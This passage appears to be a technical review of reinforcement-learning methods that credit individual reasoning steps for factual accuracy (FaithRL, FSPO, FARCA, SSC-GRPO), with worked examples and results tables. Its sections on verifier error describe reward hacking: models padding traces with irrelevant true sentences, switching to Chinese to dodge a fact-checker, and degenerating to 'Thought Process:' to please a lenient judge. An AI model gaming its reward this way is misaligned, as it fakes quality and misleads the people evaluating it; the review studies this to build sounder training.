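In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) object that methods like FSPO reward statements that are correct but irrelevant, such as "Paris is in France". Their method, also called FaithRL, checks each sentence against only the facts needed to answer the question.

The training dataset, MuSiQue-Full, breaks each question into smaller ones. For example, a question about when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died becomes two questions, who wrote the song and when that person died. A large language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, turns the answers into an evidence set of two statements, that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. The same model then acts as the verifier. A sentence gets 1 if it contains meaningful reasoning that the evidence set supports, while all other sentences, including plans and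 restatements, get 0.

The model being trained receives each question with a set of documents. Some questions can't be answered because the documents lack a necessary fact, and the correct response to these is "I don't know".

#### The geometric reward

The reward for the answer depends on how the model performed before training. Let x₀ be the share of questions it got right, including correct refusals, and y₀ the share it got wrong. The reward is

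- +y₀ for a right answer or a correct refusal,
- 0 for refusing a question that has an answer,
- −x₀ for a wrong answer.

On an answerable question, an attempt with probability p of being right has an average reward of py₀ − (1 − p)x₀. Attempting therefore has a higher average reward than refusing when p is above x₀/(x₀ + y₀). Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on 54.1% of the MuSiQue-Full test questions and wrong on 32.8%, which would put the threshold at 62%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right on 59.2% and wrong on 16.3%, which would put it at 78%. A model that starts out more reliable therefore needs a higher probability of being right before attempting is better than refusing.

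The name comes from a plot with the right-answer rate on one axis and the wrong-answer rate on the other. Gui and colleagues measure progress by the area of a triangle between the origin, the model's starting point and its new position. This works out as the truthful helpfulness score:

score = new right rate − (x₀/y₀) × new wrong rate.

The average reward is this score multiplied by y₀, so training directly targets the paper's main measure of success, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the match inexact. The rates of right and wrong answers are a fairer way to compare methods that were not designed around the score.

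#### The weight on each sentence

GRPO turns the geometric rewards into one advantage for each rollout, and the verifier's marks then set how much of it each sentence receives.

| | Rollout's advantage is positive | Rollout's advantage is zero or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Supported sentence | 1 | α |
| Unsupported sentence | α | 1 |

The setting α lies between 0 and 1, and the main experiments use 0. At that value, training rewards only the supported sentences in a successful trace and penalizes only the unsupported sentences in a failed one. Whatever the value of α, training never penalizes a sentence in a successful trace or rewards one in a failed trace.

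Suppose the evidence set for the Curie question consists of B's three statements. Rollouts A and B have advantages of +1, and C and D have −1, whatever the values of x₀ and y₀. The Kraków sentence gets 0, so it isn't penalized directly. The error can still become rarer, because B's sentence gets +1 for putting "Warsaw" in the same position, and raising the probability of one word lowers that of the alternatives. "Paris is in France" gets −1 instead of FSPO's +1.39.

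Rollout C shows the drawback of this stricter standard. Its sentence about Curie's birthplace is in the evidence set and is not penalized, but the true sentences about the Russian Empire get −1 because the expected solution doesn't require them. Because the geometric reward depends only on the answer, a group in which every rollout answers correctly still gives no training signal.

#### What the experiments found

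Gui and colleagues tested the trained models on three question sets, weighting answerable and unanswerable questions equally. The table shows the average percentages of right and wrong responses. The remaining responses are refusals of answerable questions.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 30.4 | 67.8 | 16.2 |
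| Answer-only GRPO | 80.7 | 16.1 | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| TruthRL | 81.2 | 13.1 | 82.2 | 9.3 |
| KnowRL | 78.7 | 17.7 | 75.8 | 20.1 |
| FSPO | 73.0 | 11.8 | 66.0 | 18.3 |
| Gui and colleagues | 84.3 | 9.8 | 82.4 | 7.3 |

Qwen did worse after FSPO training than with no training. Llama gave fewer wrong answers with FSPO than with GRPO, but it refused about 49% of answerable MuSiQue questions, compared with about 14% with GRPO. FSPO was not designed for questions with missing evidence, and its developers did not run this test, so the results are better evidence about FSPO on this task than about the method in general.

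Gui and colleagues' detailed results suggest that their method partly trades helpfulness for honesty, although they describe the result as a real gain in capability and not just a trade. On answerable questions, GRPO gave more right answers than their method with both models and on all three question sets, averaging 80.2% against 77.0% with Llama and 78.2% against 70.7% with Qwen. Their method did better on unanswerable questions, correctly declining 91.7% with Llama and 94.1% with Qwen, compared with 81.1% and 87.5% for GRPO. It also gave fewer wrong answers to answerable questions, so it would suit a user who minds errors more than refusals.

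Some of those errors are debatable. One question was where Henri Christophe and other slaves held an uprising from 1791 to 1804. The expected answer was Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, but the researchers had removed the document that named it. The GRPO model answered "Haiti", which counted as a hallucination, while their own model abstained.

The geometric reward accounts for most of the drop in wrong answers. With Qwen, it cut them from 14.4% under GRPO to 8.8% without sentence weights. Adding the weights cut wrong answers further to 7.3% and raised right answers from 79.8% to 82.4%. The weights alone reduced wrong answers only to 12.0% and lowered right answers to 77.8%. The two parts work better together, but these differences are small and the paper doesn't report a range across repeated runs.

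The traces changed more than the answers. During Qwen's training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO and TruthRL produced no meaningful improvement. The verifier counts plans as unsupported, so the rise could reflect less planning as well as fewer unsupported claims. In the paper's two worked examples, the model's traces have three steps, while GRPO's have six. The checks increased GPU time by 13.7%.

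### Nie and colleagues: restarting from the last supported step

Nie and colleagues' FaithRL is for small reasoning models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, that answer questions from a passage in the prompt. These models often make claims that the passage doesn't support. When the researchers checked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on questions about news articles, 67.4% of its answers agreed with the article, but only 6% of its traces had no unsupported sentences.

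#### Rewards for sentences

The method uses HHEM-2.1 as its process reward model, but with two labels instead of FSPO's three. A sentence scores +1 if the passage supports it and −1 if not. The reward then depends on the answer:

- After a wrong answer, every sentence in the trace gets −1.
- After a right answer, each sentence gets its own label, less any penalty for repetition.
- The answer itself gets +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

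A token's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all trace tokens in the group. If the twelve sentences in the Curie example are the same length, the average is −0.17, so the Kraków sentence gets an advantage of −0.83 and the true sentences in A and B get +1.17. Every sentence in C and D gets −0.83, whether true or false.

This design can correct an error that every rollout shares. In a group of four rollouts like A, the average is 0.33, so the Kraków sentence gets −1.33 and the true sentences get +0.67. FSPO and Gui and colleagues' method would both give zero. But when every rollout is wrong, all the sentence rewards are −1, so the signal disappears.

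#### Rewards from resampling

Nie and colleagues add a second attempt to avoid penalizing true sentences for a later mistake. When the verifier finds an unsupported sentence, the method cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue from there. Suppose the model correctly writes that Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is in Poland, then gives Poland's capital as Kraków. The method keeps the first two sentences, and the model continues from them, this time naming Warsaw.

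The original trace has a reward of −1 and the new one +1, so the rewards for the two sentences they share average to zero. Only the sentences after the cut differ, and the model learns from that contrast which step went wrong. In general, if the original trace has reward R and the new one R′, the shared part gets (R + R′)/2 on average. The new ending's reward is (R′ − R)/2 above that average, and the original ending's is the same amount below it.

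The new continuation earned a higher reward in 83% of cases for the distilled model and in 66% for Qwen3-1.7B, which made fewer mistakes to begin with. If a trace has no unsupported sentence, the method samples another trace from scratch so that every question has 16 attempts, the same number as the baselines.

#### True sentences as padding

The concern about rewarding true but useless statements arose in practice. In one training example, the question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The distilled model wrote many sentences repeating who directed each film and noting that this "aligns with" the passage. It gave both directors' dates of birth but never compared them.

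Nie and colleagues penalize a supported sentence that nearly paraphrases an earlier one. The reward drops by another 0.2 with each further paraphrase of the same sentence, so the fifth paraphrase earns nothing. They also penalize repeated strings of words. Neither penalty depends on relevance, so a trace can still earn credit for any fact in the passage, even one that doesn't bear on the question.

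#### What the experiments found

The researchers trained on 8,000 questions and tested on five datasets. In the table, "supported" is the percentage of answers that a judge model considered consistent with the passage, and F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: supported | F1 | Qwen3-0.6B: supported | F1 | Qwen3-1.7B: supported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
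| None | 66.2 | 44.9 | 81.3 | 60.2 | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| Answer-only GRPO | 77.3 | 38.7 | 80.0 | 63.7 | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| FSPO, with the passage in the prompt | 69.5 | 54.2 | 81.7 | 61.5 | 90.2 | 69.5 |
| Nie and colleagues | 79.8 | 62.3 | 83.5 | 65.1 | 91.5 | 73.7 |

Their method scores best on every average, but it improves support greatly over the untrained model only for the distilled model. The gain is about 2 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 1 point for Qwen3-1.7B. GRPO reduced the consistency of Qwen3-1.7B's answers with the passage from 90.1% to 81.8%, even as the F1 score rose slightly.

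Resampling seems to matter more than the sentence rewards. Without it, the distilled model's answers were supported 67.2% of the time, barely more than before training and well below GRPO's 77.3%. The F1 score was 54.3, close to FSPO's.

The strongest evidence comes from the traces, because the researchers checked them with Qwen3-32B, a different model from the one that set the rewards. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in the distilled model's traces fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right, and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. A model could lower this share by padding its traces with supported sentences, so the researchers also looked at only the sentences that most affected the answer. They found these by removing sentences one at a time and measuring how much less likely the answer became. Among these sentences, the unsupported share fell from 19.3%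 to 5.0% for the distilled model when the answer was right, and from 7.0% to 4.9% for Qwen3-1.7B.

They also tracked the distilled model during answer-only training. Its answers became better supported, but fewer of its traces were free of unsupported sentences. This is close to a before-and-after test of whether outcome rewards promote false steps, although it concerns misreading a passage, not recalling a fact. The measure also counts a trace as a failure if it contains one unsupported sentence, so longer traces are more likely to fail. GRPO's outputs averaged about 1,030 tokens during training, three times as long as the new method's.

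#### Can a harmless false step cause a later error?

A false claim in a trace can matter even when the answer is right. Nie and colleagues tested this by collecting cases where a model had answered correctly after an unsupported step, and having GPT-5.2 write new questions based on that step. In the Curie example, one such question might be "In which city was Marie Curie born?" The distilled model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of the new questions and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%.

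This shows that some of the false steps reflect errors that can resurface, but the percentages overstate how often that happens. The prompt told GPT-5.2 to write highly adversarial questions with added distractions, and the researchers kept the one in five that caused the most errors. They didn't write equally difficult questions from supported steps for comparison. The test is more useful for ranking the trained models on the same questions. The distilled model's answers were supported 40.5% of the time before training, 44.5% after FSPO, 52.9% after GRPO and 65.5% after the researchers' own method.

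### How the methods treat the same sentence

All three methods treat each sentence as a step and build on GRPO, but they credit different sentences. The table gives each method's advantages for the Curie example, before any resampling. The values assume that the evidence for FSPO and for Nie and colleagues covers every true claim, and that the evidence set for Gui and colleagues contains only B's three statements.

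| Sentence | FSPO | Gui and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Curie was born in Kraków (false) | −0.28 | 0 | −0.83 |
| A: Kraków is in Poland (true) | +0.28 | 0 | +1.17 |
| A: Poland's capital is Warsaw (true) | +0.28 | +1 | +1.17 |
| B: each sentence (true) | +1.39 | +1 | +1.17 |
| C: Curie was born in Warsaw (true) | +0.28 | 0 | −0.83 |
| C: Warsaw then belonged to the Russian Empire (true) | +0.28 | −1 | −0.83 |
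| D: Curie was born in Paris (false) | −1.39 | −1 | −0.83 |
| D: Paris is in France (true) | +1.39 | −1 | −0.83 |

The largest disagreement is over true sentences that precede a wrong answer. FSPO rewards them. Gui and colleagues neither reward nor penalize them if the answer needs them, and penalize them if it doesn't. Nie and colleagues penalize them all unless resampling produces a better ending. Rewarding these sentences protects good partial reasoning but also encourages the model to include irrelevant facts. Penalties discourage padding, but they also make the model less likely to repeat true statements that happened to precede an error. Gui and colleagues' method requires a list of the facts needed to answer each question, which few datasets provide.

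The methods also treat connecting remarks, such as "Wait, let me check", differently. In FSPO, such a remark keeps the rollout's advantage if the verifier labels it neutral. Gui and colleagues give it no credit in a good rollout and the full penalty in a bad one. Nie and colleagues use no neutral label in training, so the remark's reward after a right answer depends on whether HHEM-2.1 counts it as supported.

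The information in the prompt matters as much as the way credit is assigned. FSPO's original prompts contain only the question, so a false sentence is a failure of recall, and training has to change what the model states from memory. The two FaithRL methods put documents in the prompt, so an unsupported sentence may be a misreading, an invention or a true fact that the documents omit. Gui and colleagues' prompt even lets the model use its own knowledge, while their verifier is instructed to ignore anything outside the evidence set. Both methods' results therefore show that a model can learn to stay closer to a text, which is useful for search and document tasks, but not that it remembers facts more accurately. The only test of recall in either paper shows a modest effect. Nie and colleagues' method raised the distilled model's score from 34.6 to 39.7 on TruthfulQA and from 45.9 to 50.1 on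 HaluEval-QA, where answer-only GRPO reached 50.9.

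## What if the fact-checker is wrong or a sentence mixes true and false claims?

FSPO and the two FaithRL methods give each sentence one label and use the verifier's verdict as is, so they can assign credit to the wrong words. Suppose the model puts rollout A's argument in a single sentence: "Curie was born in Kraków, which is in Poland, whose capital is Warsaw." The first claim is false and the other two are true, so no single label fits. If the verifier misjudges a claim, training pushes the model in the wrong direction even when the sentence makes only that claim.

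Xie and colleagues designed FARCA (Fact-Aligned Reliability-Aware Credit Assignment) to address both problems. It assigns credit to the words that express each claim and puts less weight on the fact-checker's verdicts when they don't seem to rest on the evidence. It handles mixed sentences fairly well, but its protection against a mistaken fact-checker is weaker, especially for claims that the evidence doesn't cover.

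### A pilot on 100 questions

To see how often these problems arise, Xie and colleagues first had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reason about 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Many traces and many individual steps mixed true and false claims. When all the claims in a trace or step shared one credit, a substantial portion of the claims got a credit with the wrong sign.

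The researchers then looked for a way to identify trustworthy verdicts without asking a human each time. They ran three verifiers with different designs (HHEM, AlignScore and MiniCheck) and compared the verdicts with human labels. For each claim, they removed the most relevant sentence from the evidence, ran the verifier again and measured how much its score changed. They sorted the claims into four equal groups, from the smallest change to the largest, and all three verifiers were more accurate in each successive group.

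If a verifier still rates "Curie was born in Warsaw" as supported after the sentence about her birthplace is removed, its score may reflect how plausible the claim sounds. Xie and colleagues compared the effect of removing the relevant sentence with two other measures, the effect of removing a random sentence and how far the score was from the cutoff between supported and unsupported. They built FARCA on the effect of removing the relevant sentence.

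The pilot is small, and its traces came from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, while the models trained later were ordinary 3-billion-parameter ones. It also measured the verifiers before any training. Training changes what a model writes, so the pattern might not last.

### Matching each claim to its words

FARCA splits the trace into sentences and drops those with nothing to check, such as formatting remarks. GPT-4o breaks each remaining sentence into atomic facts and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie". For each fact, it also copies the shortest part of the original sentence that expresses it.

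One example in the prompt splits "Marie Curie was a famous chemist, physicist, and writer" into three claims and ties them to the words "Marie Curie was a famous chemist", "physicist" and "writer". If only the last claim were false, only the word "writer" would get the penalty.

Rules then check the matches. If a name appears twice in a sentence, for instance, FARCA works from left to right so that a later claim doesn't attach to the earlier mention. It discards any claim it can't locate. Words that belong to several claims get the average of their advantages, and words that belong to none keep the rollout's ordinary advantage.

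About 98.3% of the extracted claims had a match during training, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o extracted every claim or chose the right words for each one.

### Removing the key sentence

The verifier, HHEM-2.1-Open, gives each claim a support score h between 0 and 1. FARCA stretches this to a scale from −1 to +1:

r = 2h − 1.

It then removes the evidence sentence closest in meaning to the claim, scores the claim again to get a new value r′, and turns the change into a weight:

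Δ = |r − r′|

w = sigmoid((Δ − 0.16) / 0.2).

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and converts zero into 0.5. The value 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data, so a claim with a typical change gets a weight of about 0.5. The value 0.2 controls how quickly the weight rises. Because r covers twice the range of h, Δ is twice the change in the support score.

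The claim's new advantage is a blend of the rollout's advantage, A, and a version that the verdict has corrected:

new advantage = (1 − w)A + w·r·|A|.

When the weight is 1 and r is +1 or −1, this is the sign flip that FSPO applies to whole sentences. A claim with a weight near 0 would keep the rollout's advantage.

Suppose a claim has a support score of 0.9 in a rollout that ended badly, so r is 0.8 and A is −1. If support falls to 0.3 without the key sentence, Δ is 1.2, the weight is 0.99, and the new advantage is about +0.79, so training encourages the claim even though the rollout failed. If support falls only to 0.88, Δ is 0.04, the weight is 0.35, and the advantage stays negative at about −0.36. The verifier's score for the claim is the same in both cases, but FARCA gives it much more weight in the first.

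The reward also uses the weight w. Each rollout earns +1 or −1 for its format, +1 or −1 for its answer, and the average of w·r over its claims. The answer term has no separate value for "I don't know", so it gives the model no incentive to refuse.

### What a low weight can mean

FARCA treats a small Δ as a sign that the verdict is unreliable, but a small Δ can have other causes. The table gives three invented cases in which the verifier makes no real mistake but the weight is still low.

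| Claim | Support with and without the key sentence | Weight | New advantage if A = +1 | New advantage if A = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and two evidence sentences state it | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.35 | +0.93 | −0.36 |
| True, but the evidence never mentions it | 0 → 0 | 0.31 | +0.38 | −1 |
| False, and one evidence sentence contradicts it | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.38 | +0.26 | −0.98 |

In the first case, FARCA removes only one sentence, so the other still supports the claim. The verdict is well founded, but FARCA treats it the same as one based on plausibility, and a true claim in a failed rollout is still partly penalized.

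The second case is more serious. As with FSPO, a low HHEM score may mean only that the passages don't address the claim. FARCA converts a support score of 0 to −1, its value for a contradiction. Xie and colleagues describe 0 on the converted scale as neutral, but a claim gets that value only if its support score is 0.5. If the evidence never mentions the claim, removing a sentence from that evidence would change nothing, so Δ would be 0. The claim's weight would still be 0.31, the lowest value the formula allows. In a successful rollout, that would reduce the claim's advantage from +1 to about +0.38.

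The reward adds to this pressure by giving a factual score of 0 to a trace with no checkable claims, but −0.31 to a trace whose only claims are true but missing from the evidence. A model could therefore gain by leaving out useful background facts. Xie and colleagues found that the share of trace tokens covered by matched claims rose early in training and then stayed higher, so the models didn't respond by making fewer claims overall. They might still have favoured claims that the passages covered.

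The third case shows that the weight can also prevent a real error from being corrected. "Curie was born in Kraków" gets almost no support when the evidence says Warsaw, and it may get almost none even after that sentence is removed from the evidence. In rollout A, the claim would then keep a positive advantage of +0.26. FARCA can reverse a positive advantage only if the weight is above one half, and for a claim like this, the support score would have to change by more than about 0.08. The correction therefore depends on whether the verifier gives a claim a noticeably higher score when the evidence doesn't mention it than when the evidence contradicts it.

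In the training records, only 36.3% of claims had a Δ above 0.16, and the formula reversed the advantage in 10.7% of cases. Many of the other cases needed no reversal because the verdict already agreed with the rollout's advantage. Where the two conflicted, Xie and colleagues report an average correction of 77.1% for contradicted claims and 75.6% for supported ones, and say these corrections reliably flip the sign. That is right if 100% means a complete reversal, from +1 to −1, but if it means a change as large as the original advantage, the average correction falls just short of flipping the sign.

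They also take the average weight of 0.512 as evidence that the weights are informative, because it hasn't collapsed to 0 or 1. But the formula can't produce a weight below 0.31, so the average couldn't have collapsed to 0. A better test would compare the weights with human judgments of the verdicts late in training.

### How much each part contributed

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with one part of FARCA removed at a time. The table gives the average score on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval-QA.

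| Version | Average of the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full FARCA | 25.36 |
| Whole sentences share the average credit of their claims | 24.40 |
| Every verdict has a weight of 1 | 24.43 |
| Each score becomes −1, 0 or +1 | 24.89 |

Matching claims to tokens and weighting the verdicts each added a little under one point, and the continuous score added half a point. The matching ablation is a fair test because it changed only which tokens received credit and kept the claims, weights and rewards the same.

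These differences are small. On TruthfulQA, the full method beat the version without token matching by 0.89 points, or about 7 of the benchmark's 817 questions. Three runs with different settings for how quickly the weight rises give a rough idea of the noise. Their averages were 25.31, 25.36 and 25.47, while removing either main part changed the average by much more. That makes the gains more believable, though three runs are too few to confirm them.

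The full method's scores on TruthfulQA and HalluQA correspond to whole numbers of questions (371 of 817 and 116 of 450), but the ablated versions' scores don't. Xie and colleagues may have averaged the ablations over several runs or scored them in some other way. If so, the ablations' scores are less directly comparable with the full method's than they appear.

The three settings also differ in how much they penalize claims missing from the evidence. In a successful rollout, such a claim would keep an advantage of +0.66 at the lowest setting and only +0.26 at the highest, yet the benchmark scores hardly changed. Either such claims were rare in the training traces or penalizing them does little harm on short questions, but the experiment doesn't show which.

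The continuous score has some outside support. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), a paper on checking answers against retrieved documents, found that more than 40% of claims got an AlignScore value between 0.1 and 0.9, often because the documents supported them only in part. The values matched human labels closely, with an average calibration error of 0.05, so rounding them to yes or no would discard information. However, this evidence is about AlignScore, which FARCA used only in its pilot, while its training used HHEM.

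### The cost of checking every claim

FARCA needs GPT-4o, a proprietary model, to extract claims throughout training. Xie and colleagues used 2,000 factual questions with six rollouts each, or 12,000 traces. If each trace has ten sentences worth checking, one pass over this small dataset takes 120,000 GPT-4o calls. The verifier must also score every claim twice. However, FARCA doesn't have to search for evidence, because each question comes with its Wikipedia passages.

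Methods that split a text into claims and check them one by one can take more than 100 seconds per response, according to *VeriFastScore*. At that speed, 12,000 traces would take two weeks if processed one after another. *VeriFastScore* instead fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to extract and verify all the claims in one pass, using search results as evidence. The model's scores correlate with those of the slower method at 0.94 when comparing whole systems and at 0.80 for individual responses. The lower figure is more relevant to GRPO, which compares individual rollouts. FARCA would also need each claim matched to the words that express it.

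Claim extraction can fail without anyone noticing. Amatya and colleagues note that FActScore's extraction method was designed for biographies and doesn't carry over to other subjects. They also cite a criticism of SAFE, a pipeline for more general text, whose relevance check reportedly discards many verifiable claims. A lost claim makes an evaluation score less accurate, while in FARCA its words keep the rollout's ordinary advantage, so a lost false claim in a successful trace gets the full reward. Extraction also has to separate assertions from guesses the model is still considering, which evaluators sometimes misread.

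### When random errors are tolerable

Most research on verifier error comes from mathematics and programming, where the right verdict is easier to know. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier error in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the pattern of the errors matters more than their frequency.

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. If errors are random, meaning that they don't depend on anything else about the output, their combined effect on training comes down to one number:

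J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any constant boost from false positives. The average reward difference between right and wrong outputs is then J times its original value, though dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale again. A J between 0 and 1 slows learning, a J of zero stops it, and a negative J makes the model worse. One language-model verifier in the review accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its J is 0.50 (1 − 0.336 − 0.162), so about half the reward difference would remain if those errors were random.

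Training can withstand a lot of random error. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. J is still 0.4 at that error rate, so in theory learning should only have slowed. In another experiment, reversing the rewards for 10% of individual outputs lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The formula helps predict the direction of learning, but experiments are needed to find how much error a particular model can tolerate.

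A fact-checker's errors are probably not random. If it rejects whatever its passages don't mention, it will reject the same true claim every time the model makes it. If it accepts whatever sounds plausible, it will keep accepting the same kinds of false claims. During training, the model can learn to avoid those true claims and make more of the false ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a case of such avoidance, in which a model learned to answer in Chinese because the fact-checker rejected its answers in English.

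The fact-checker's accuracy can also change during training. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Nobody has directly shown the same decline for verifiers that have a reference, as FARCA's does, but the possibility is a reason to repeat the pilot's measurements on the trained models.

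### Why leniency is worse

The most damaging error is a false positive that the model can learn to trigger. In a controlled arithmetic experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Real verifiers can be exploited in similar ways. In another study from the review, a language-model judge tended to approve outputs that began like reasoning, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs came to contain only the words "Thought Process:".

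The obvious way to inflate a factuality score is to pad the response with repeated or uninformative claims. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) proposes a filter that keeps only distinct, informative claims, and it could in principle also run before a reward is computed.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they could compute the exact quality of every explanation. The test uses access rules that allow or block a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model gives the decision and cites the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out which features mattered. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and leaving out the rest.

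They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact verifier and with several worse ones. Its true score on new rules was 0.731 before training. The table shows the results of the first run with each verifier.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards | Features cited, start → end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
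| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678 | 5.8 → 4.3 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Lenient: accepts any set of features that is enough to fix the decision | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 |
| Lenient: checks only that no relevant feature is missing | 0.692 | 7.4 at the end, from 6.1 |

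Both lenient verifiers ignored unnecessary features, and the model learned to add them. In one explanation, it cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. The first lenient verifier scored the final model at 0.940 on the new rules, although its true score had fallen to 0.667. With the verifier that checked only the decision, almost every output soon had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal.

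Random errors on 15% of features left the model about as badly off as the lenient verifiers did, so the raw scores don't show that leniency always does more damage than noise. That is heavy noise, though, affecting about 80% of explanations when each has ten features. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared the damage with how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting only the training steps that produced a signal. For the same amount of wrong ranking, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. Leniency is also harder to notice, because the lenient verifiers gave near-perfect scores as the explanations got worse, while a noisy verifier's score fell below the true one.

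The direction of the result held up better than its size. When the experiment was repeated with other software and a second model, the first lenient verifier reduced the true score in all ten runs, clearly so in seven. The loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the difference is unexplained. The ratio was 3.2 in the new runs, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. All the models were small and the task is very different from recalling facts, so the earlier figure of 2.3 shouldn't be used in estimates for a factuality reward.

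They advise auditing a verifier before training by giving it pairs of texts of known quality and counting how often it prefers the worse one. If some bias is unavoidable, they recommend strictness over leniency. By that standard, FARCA's treatment of unmentioned claims is the safer choice, though it discourages true statements.

FARCA's weight gives only partial protection against a lenient verifier. If HHEM gives a false but plausible claim a support score of 0.9 with or without the key sentence, the weight of 0.31 cuts the claim's factual reward from 0.80 to 0.25, but the model still gains from stating it. The problem is harder when shared wording misleads the verifier. It might score "Curie was born in Kraków" at 0.8 because the evidence contains "Curie was born in Warsaw", and at 0.1 once that sentence is removed. Because the score depends so heavily on the evidence, FARCA would give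 this wrong verdict a weight of more than 0.99.

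## What can steps be checked against when no reference text is supplied?

KnowRL, FSPO and FARCA can train only on questions that someone has already matched to Wikipedia passages, and most questions people ask a model haven't been matched to any. Without matched passages, researchers have tried checking steps against the model's other attempts at the same question, its internal activity, the knowledge of a separate reward model, and the documents a model finds with a search tool.

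### Agreement between rollouts

GRPO already samples several rollouts for every question. If most of them give Curie's birthplace as Warsaw and one gives Kraków, the disagreement points to a possible error without any outside evidence. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a training method called Step-Level Self-Consistency GRPO (SSC-GRPO). It targets mid-trace errors about facts that the model gets right when asked separately.

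To measure how common these errors are, they gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 2,500 problems and had a much larger model check the answers. When an answer was wrong, the larger model located the first step that made the reasoning go wrong. If that step was a factual error rather than a conflict with the problem or an earlier line, the larger model rewrote it as a standalone question for the small model. In 22.8% of all the problems, the small model made a factual error in its reasoning but answered the standalone question correctly. It got both wrong in only 3.8%. A second checking model gave similar figures, 21.0% and 4.4%.

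The facts here are mathematical, such as a formula or a sum. In one example, the model lists the divisors of 220 correctly but adds them up to 304 instead of 284. If the model gets the sum right when asked separately, that doesn't prove the surrounding text caused the error, because a model that makes random errors would usually get it right on a second try. Asking the model to continue again from the same point in the trace would help distinguish the two explanations.

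Hu and colleagues' other experiment gives better evidence that context interferes. They added irrelevant but misleading conditions to problems without changing the answers, and the model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% on grade-school problems and from 78.0% to 71.2% on MATH-500.

### Turning agreement into a weight

SSC-GRPO compares each step with the reasoning in every other rollout. The model in training acts as its own judge. It gives a label of +1 if the other rollout entails the step, −1 if it contradicts the step, and 0 otherwise. The step's agreement score, r, is the sum of these labels, each multiplied by 0.8 if the other rollout's answer was right and by 0.2 if it was wrong. The score then sets a weight:

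w = clip(1 + sign(A) × 0.05 × (r − mean r) / standard deviation of r, 0.8, 1.2)

new advantage = w × A.

The mean and standard deviation cover the steps of the same trace, and the clip keeps the weight between 0.8 and 1.2. Steps with more agreement get more credit when the rollout's advantage is positive and less of the penalty when it is negative.

The table shows rollout A from the Curie example in two invented groups of eight, assuming the judge makes no mistakes. In the first group, six other rollouts are like B (born in Warsaw, right answer) and one is like D (born in Paris, wrong answer). In the second, six others are like A, and the eighth also says Curie was born in Kraków but wrongly gives Kraków as Poland's capital. Seven of the eight answers are right in each group, so A's ordinary advantage is +0.38 in both.

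| Claim in rollout A | First group: agreement | Weight | New advantage | Second group: agreement | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Kraków (false) | −5.0 | 0.94 | +0.35 | +5.0 | 1.04 | +0.39 |
| Kraków is in Poland (true) | 0 | 1.00 | +0.38 | +5.0 | 1.04 | +0.39 |
| Poland's capital is Warsaw (true) | +4.8 | 1.06 | +0.40 | +4.6 | 0.93 | +0.35 |

In the first group, all the other rollouts contradict the Kraków claim, yet the claim's advantage only drops from +0.38 to +0.35. The weight cannot change an advantage's sign, and it rarely gets near its limits. To get there, a step would have to be four standard deviations from the trace's mean, which is impossible in a trace with fewer than 17 steps. If all eight answers are right, the advantage is zero, so multiplying it by a weight has no effect.

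Every rollout in the second group repeats the false claim, so that claim gets extra credit. The true claim about Poland's capital loses credit because one rollout contradicts it.

### Small gains from a small weight

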